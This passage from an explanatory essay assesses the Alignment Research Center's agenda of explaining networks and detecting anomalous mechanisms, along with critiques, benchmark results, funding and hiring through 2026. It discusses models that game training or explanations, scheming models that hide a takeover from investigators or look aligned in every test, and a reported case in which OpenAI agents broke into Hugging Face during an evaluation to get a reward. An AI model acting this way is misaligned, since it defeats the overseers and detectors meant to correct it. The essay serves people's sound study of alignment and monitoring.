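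Matolcsi agreed that odds of 10–20% would make the work clearly worthwhile. He also saw a decent chance that ARC would find a useful empirical technique, as interpretability researchers had with sparse autoencoders. But he considered it inefficient to pursue a very unlikely plan for its by-products, and believed that ARC's staff would do something else if they shared his pessimism. He asked people to judge ARC's results by the same standards as other interpretability research, and not to think less of ARC for having had a larger plan.

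Matolcsi's estimate applies to the plan as he knew it in January 2025. Mike Winer wrote on ARC's blog in 2026 that much of what ARC now considers central does not appear in Matolcsi's posts. When Christiano told Matolcsi in 2026 that the new answers were bolder and easier to falsify, Matolcsi thanked him but said he was no longer close enough to the work to engage with it, and he did not give a new estimate.

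### Scarce researchers and short timelines

ARC needs few people, but some of them would be valuable elsewhere. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and did early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, now a standard way of training language models. He could clearly help developers make better use of existing methods. Less is probably lost when ARC employs a mathematician or physicist whose skills fit its problems better than they fit a company's training pipeline.

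One reader also raised the concern that if ARC finds compact explanations of how AI systems perform difficult tasks, developers might use them to build systems that perform the same tasks more efficiently. ARC's work could then speed up the development it is meant to make safer. Christiano's calculation does not include this possibility.

The argument from time is harder to answer. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) writes that full automation of AI research could easily be several months to several years away, and that OpenAI has predicted it could have the necessary capabilities within 18 months. He thinks the six months after full automation could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since researchers developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

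In the same statement he estimates the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He says these numbers communicate his beliefs and don't come from a precise model. If they refer to the same danger as his overall takeover estimate of roughly 20–30%, at least half of that risk falls within three years, and research results that arrive later could affect only the rest.

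ARC has much left to do in that time. Christiano acknowledges that it cannot yet explain even the simplest trained networks. Asked about chess programs, he said that a good explanation of the network a program uses to evaluate positions would be a very ambitious project, and perhaps half the work of explaining a large language model.

He answers that ARC should learn soon whether its approach is failing, that a backup plan is most valuable if other researchers secure more time, and that his estimate already counts only successes that come before broadly superhuman AI. The 10% estimate therefore already accounts for short timelines, and a critic who cites them has to show that it is still too high. A critic could reasonably argue this, given how far ARC is from explaining a small trained network.

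### Can a model's computation show that it is aligned?

Some readers doubted that ARC's explanations would help with alignment even if ARC could find them. One argued that alignment is a relation among a model, the people it serves, what they meant, and what happens as a result, rather than a property of the model. On this view, the same behaviour can be aligned in one setting and misaligned in another.

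The reader compared this to judging whether an employee has acted as a manager intended. That would require knowing what the manager asked for and why, whether the manager was mistaken, what the institution's rules allowed, and whether circumstances had changed enough to justify doing something else. A complete account of the employee's brain would not supply these facts. The reader accepted that explanations could give strong assurance about narrower matters, such as whether a system had concealed information or taken an irreversible step without permission.

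In reply to related questions from other readers, Christiano wrote that an explanation in ARC's sense would never contain the statement that a chess program "is not trying" to win. But the explanation has to capture how trying leads to winning, so if overseers asked for the program's chance of winning a particular game, the estimate would be lower when the program was not trying. Overseers could similarly ask how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated an incident. Christiano expects this probability to rise sharply when a model starts trying to take over.

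This replaces defining good intentions with asking what people would conclude after an investigation. It still fails if the model could hide its takeover from the investigators. Christiano suggests asking what they would find if they shut down all the AI systems and investigated at the most damaging moment, but says that even this is "far from bulletproof". He thinks ARC will eventually have to refer to whatever causes the observations, such as the diamond that makes the camera image stable. MAD was supposed to solve this problem, and he describes his ideas about it as far from complete. The critics are therefore right that ARC's present work leaves out an essential part of alignment, but they have not shown that the part it covers is useless.

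Another reader asked why a model that games its training would not also learn to game the explanations. Christiano replied that ordinary training can only respond to how a model behaves on the training examples, and an adversarial model can make that behaviour look right. Training based on explanations, he argued, could also penalise a way of thinking that would lead to bad behaviour elsewhere. This assumes explanations accurate enough to withstand the pressure of training, which ARC does not yet have.

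### Do poor benchmark results count against ARC?

None of the detectors that Redwood and EleutherAI tested used an explanation of the kind ARC proposed in 2022, because ARC had no algorithm to produce one. EleutherAI's discouraging scores on Llama therefore do not refute ARC's theory, and for the same reason the Melbourne team's later high scores with functional attribution do not support it.

The scores are still relevant to the decision to invest. ARC's supporters cannot point to a detector that works because of the theory. Some of EleutherAI's tasks left room for a better method to show an advantage, contrary to Xu's worry in 2023 that simple methods would do too well for benchmarks to be informative. ARC has not tested a detector on those tasks, so the absence of a failure there is not evidence for its theory.

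Direct tests of ARC's ideas on problems other than MAD have had mixed results. In Wu and Hilton's study of rare outputs, importance sampling beat a method built on ARC's presumption of independence. ARC's later algorithms beat sampling on shallow random networks, but sampling did better in the first round of the public contest on deep ones. ARC's successes all involve networks without the structure that training creates. For a funder judging ARC, these results are much stronger evidence than the scores on quirky models.

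### Do planted errors resemble real deception?

People who care only about detectors also have reason to question the benchmarks, because the models did not always learn the errors that EleutherAI tried to teach them. Even when Llama answered as Bob, it gave considerable weight to Alice's correct answers. EleutherAI stopped fine-tuning when the model performed best on held-out examples, so longer training probably would not have strengthened the errors without damaging the model in other ways.

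A supporter of MAD could therefore argue that the detectors failed because there was little to detect. This explains only part of the failure, since they also did badly on some tasks where Llama had learned Bob's rule.

The results on planted errors don't show whether real deception would be easier or harder to detect. It could be easier, because a scheming model has to work out whether it is being observed and whether it could get away with an attack, and that reasoning may leave a larger trace in its activations than a rule about the name Bob. But the model might reason this way all the time, so that nothing inside it switches on when it defects, which would make deception harder to detect.

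By 2026 researchers could study real misbehaviour as well as planted misbehaviour, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. Christiano sees no interesting difference in kind between a model that hacks Hugging Face to get a reward and one that would try to take over the US government. If he is right, detectors that work on incidents like this would be more convincing than ones that recognise Bob.

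But he also describes a model unlike those involved in such incidents. Current systems focus on the immediate task, and their bad behaviour is often visible afterwards. A model with long-term goals might seek the widest possible deployment, and would then do whatever made it look aligned in every test. Training would reinforce that behaviour, and developers would have no example of the model's misbehaviour until it acted on those goals.

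### Does work without a worst-case argument count as progress?

*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* describes pragmatic interpretability, whose supporters apply simple tools such as probes to concrete safety problems and learn from results on proxy tasks, instead of reverse-engineering a whole network. They expect this approach to produce monitoring tools sooner, with measurable effects. By this standard, a detector that catches most tampering on a realistic task is progress, even if nobody can show that it would catch a determined adversary.

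Christiano objects to relying on such tools alone because developers who train on behaviour are betting that the model will generalise well to situations they did not test, and the method does not guarantee this. He believes ARC's approach would probably work even if competitive training always produced models that game their training. But he also told a reader that ambitious interpretability is extremely hard and that he understands why people choose something more pragmatic.

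The reader had called it a mistake for the field to give up on complete explanations, because researchers who start from approximations cannot later recover the fundamentals they skipped. That may be true of explanations, but a monitor can be valuable without a complete explanation. Its value depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the other safeguards. An imperfect detector lowers the risk if it misses only some attacks and other safeguards would catch many of those. It adds little if one capable adversary could defeat all the safeguards at once, and in that case Christiano's demand for a stronger argument is justified.

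### Can AI systems speed up the theory?

Christiano says language models can increasingly automate ARC's technical work. In 2026 its researchers used AI heavily, and he wanted to hire an "automation lead" to build better tools, organise how ARC uses AI, and secure access to models and computing power.

If this works, the estimate of 10% could be too low, because five researchers could do the work of many more. It could also be a reason to wait. If AI systems will soon do mathematics better than people, work that now takes a theorist a year might later take a machine a week, and the theorist could spend that year on something only people can do.

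Christiano replies to the second argument that AI systems will not help equally with everything. Their strategic decisions and conceptual research may remain "slop" that looks good in the short term, and people may struggle to understand solutions in unfamiliar fields quickly enough to trust them. He therefore expects AI to be of limited help with ambitious projects that people have not already broken down into well-defined tasks. Deciding what counts as a model's "usual reason" is not a well-defined task, unlike estimating a network's average output, where a computer can score every proposed algorithm.

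AI systems can produce explanations of networks much faster than people can assess them, as an exchange under his post illustrates. One reader claimed to have already explained the AlgZoo networks, including one with 432 parameters, by calculating their accuracy from the weights. Fable, one of Anthropic's models, wrote the summary of this work, and the reader was keeping the code private because of concerns about misuse. The claim could be correct, but readers of the thread cannot check it. Even with the code, an ARC researcher would need time to work out whether it meets ARC's definition of an explanation.

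### The separate case for MAD detectors

The odds above don't apply to empirical work on MAD. Someone who gives ARC's plan no chance could still want better detectors, and Matolcsi thought they might be useful. The experiments are fairly cheap by the standards of AI research, because they use small open models and new researchers can reuse published data and code.

The main argument against further investment is that a detector's performance on one model was a poor predictor of its performance on the next, and an overseer had no good way to tell in advance whether a detector would work. Simpler safeguards also exist, such as a second language model that reads a system's outputs and reports anything suspicious. MAD is worth funding only if it catches cases that these monitors miss, and the experiments on quirky models did not measure whether it does.

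Functional attribution could plausibly be the kind of new approach that EleutherAI said might lead it to resume work on MAD. It does not depend on ARC's theory succeeding. It outperformed activation detectors on language backdoors, but it has not yet shown the same advantage on misbehaviour that nobody planted.

### What funders and groups did

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) remained small. In September 2026 it listed five full-time researchers (Christiano, Hilton, Victor Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Mike Winer) and one person in operations. The list did not include Xu or Neyman, who had explained much of ARC's earlier work to the public. Matolcsi had moved to the European AI Office.

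Open Philanthropy recommended a $1,250,000 grant to ARC in November 2022 for two years of general support, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center*, which reproduces the funder's record. The grant followed an earlier one in March 2022 and was not specifically for MAD. Open Philanthropy later gave Johnston and Belrose a grant for experiments on detectors, so the same funder backed both approaches.

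Governments have also begun to fund theoretical work on alignment. Brooks (2026) reports in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that four Canadian projects drawing on fields such as game theory, statistics and physics would each receive up to $165,000 a year. The projects joined the Alignment Project, a funding coalition led by the UK AI Security Institute. These grants show some public demand for theory, though not for ARC's theory in particular.

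The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) hiring has only loosely followed its view of its own prospects. ARC paused recruitment in January 2024. By 2025 it was inviting applications again in *Researcher (expression of interest)*, because it said its research had reached concrete problems in mathematics, theoretical computer science and machine learning. In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visiting physicist writes that people usually get a job at ARC through a ten-week research visit. He spent two weeks on small problems suited to his training in statistical physics, and found that the agenda had a clear purpose and was workable on simple examples. ARC also supervises mostly theoretical projects through MATS, a programme that trains new AI safety researchers.

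In August 2026, Christiano expected the Alignment Research Center (ARC) to grow rapidly over the following months. He was looking for a chief of staff as well as the automation lead, and planned another round of researcher hiring. ARC had earlier said it might move beyond theoretical problems if it became more pessimistic about solving them or grew large enough to take on other work as well.

By contrast, the groups that built detectors turned toward other work, as EleutherAI gave MAD a lower priority and Redwood moved to AI control. Their decisions affected experimental work far more than theoretical work, because ARC had never depended on either group to develop its explanations.

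On 9 September 2026, a month after his return, Christiano announced that he was also joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's commercial arm. He joined the board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI, and became a non-voting observer on the commercial arm's board. He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices.

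He also still works one day a week for the US government, as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The OpenAI Foundation says that in this role he will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. In August he had said that ARC's research would be his main focus for the next six months.
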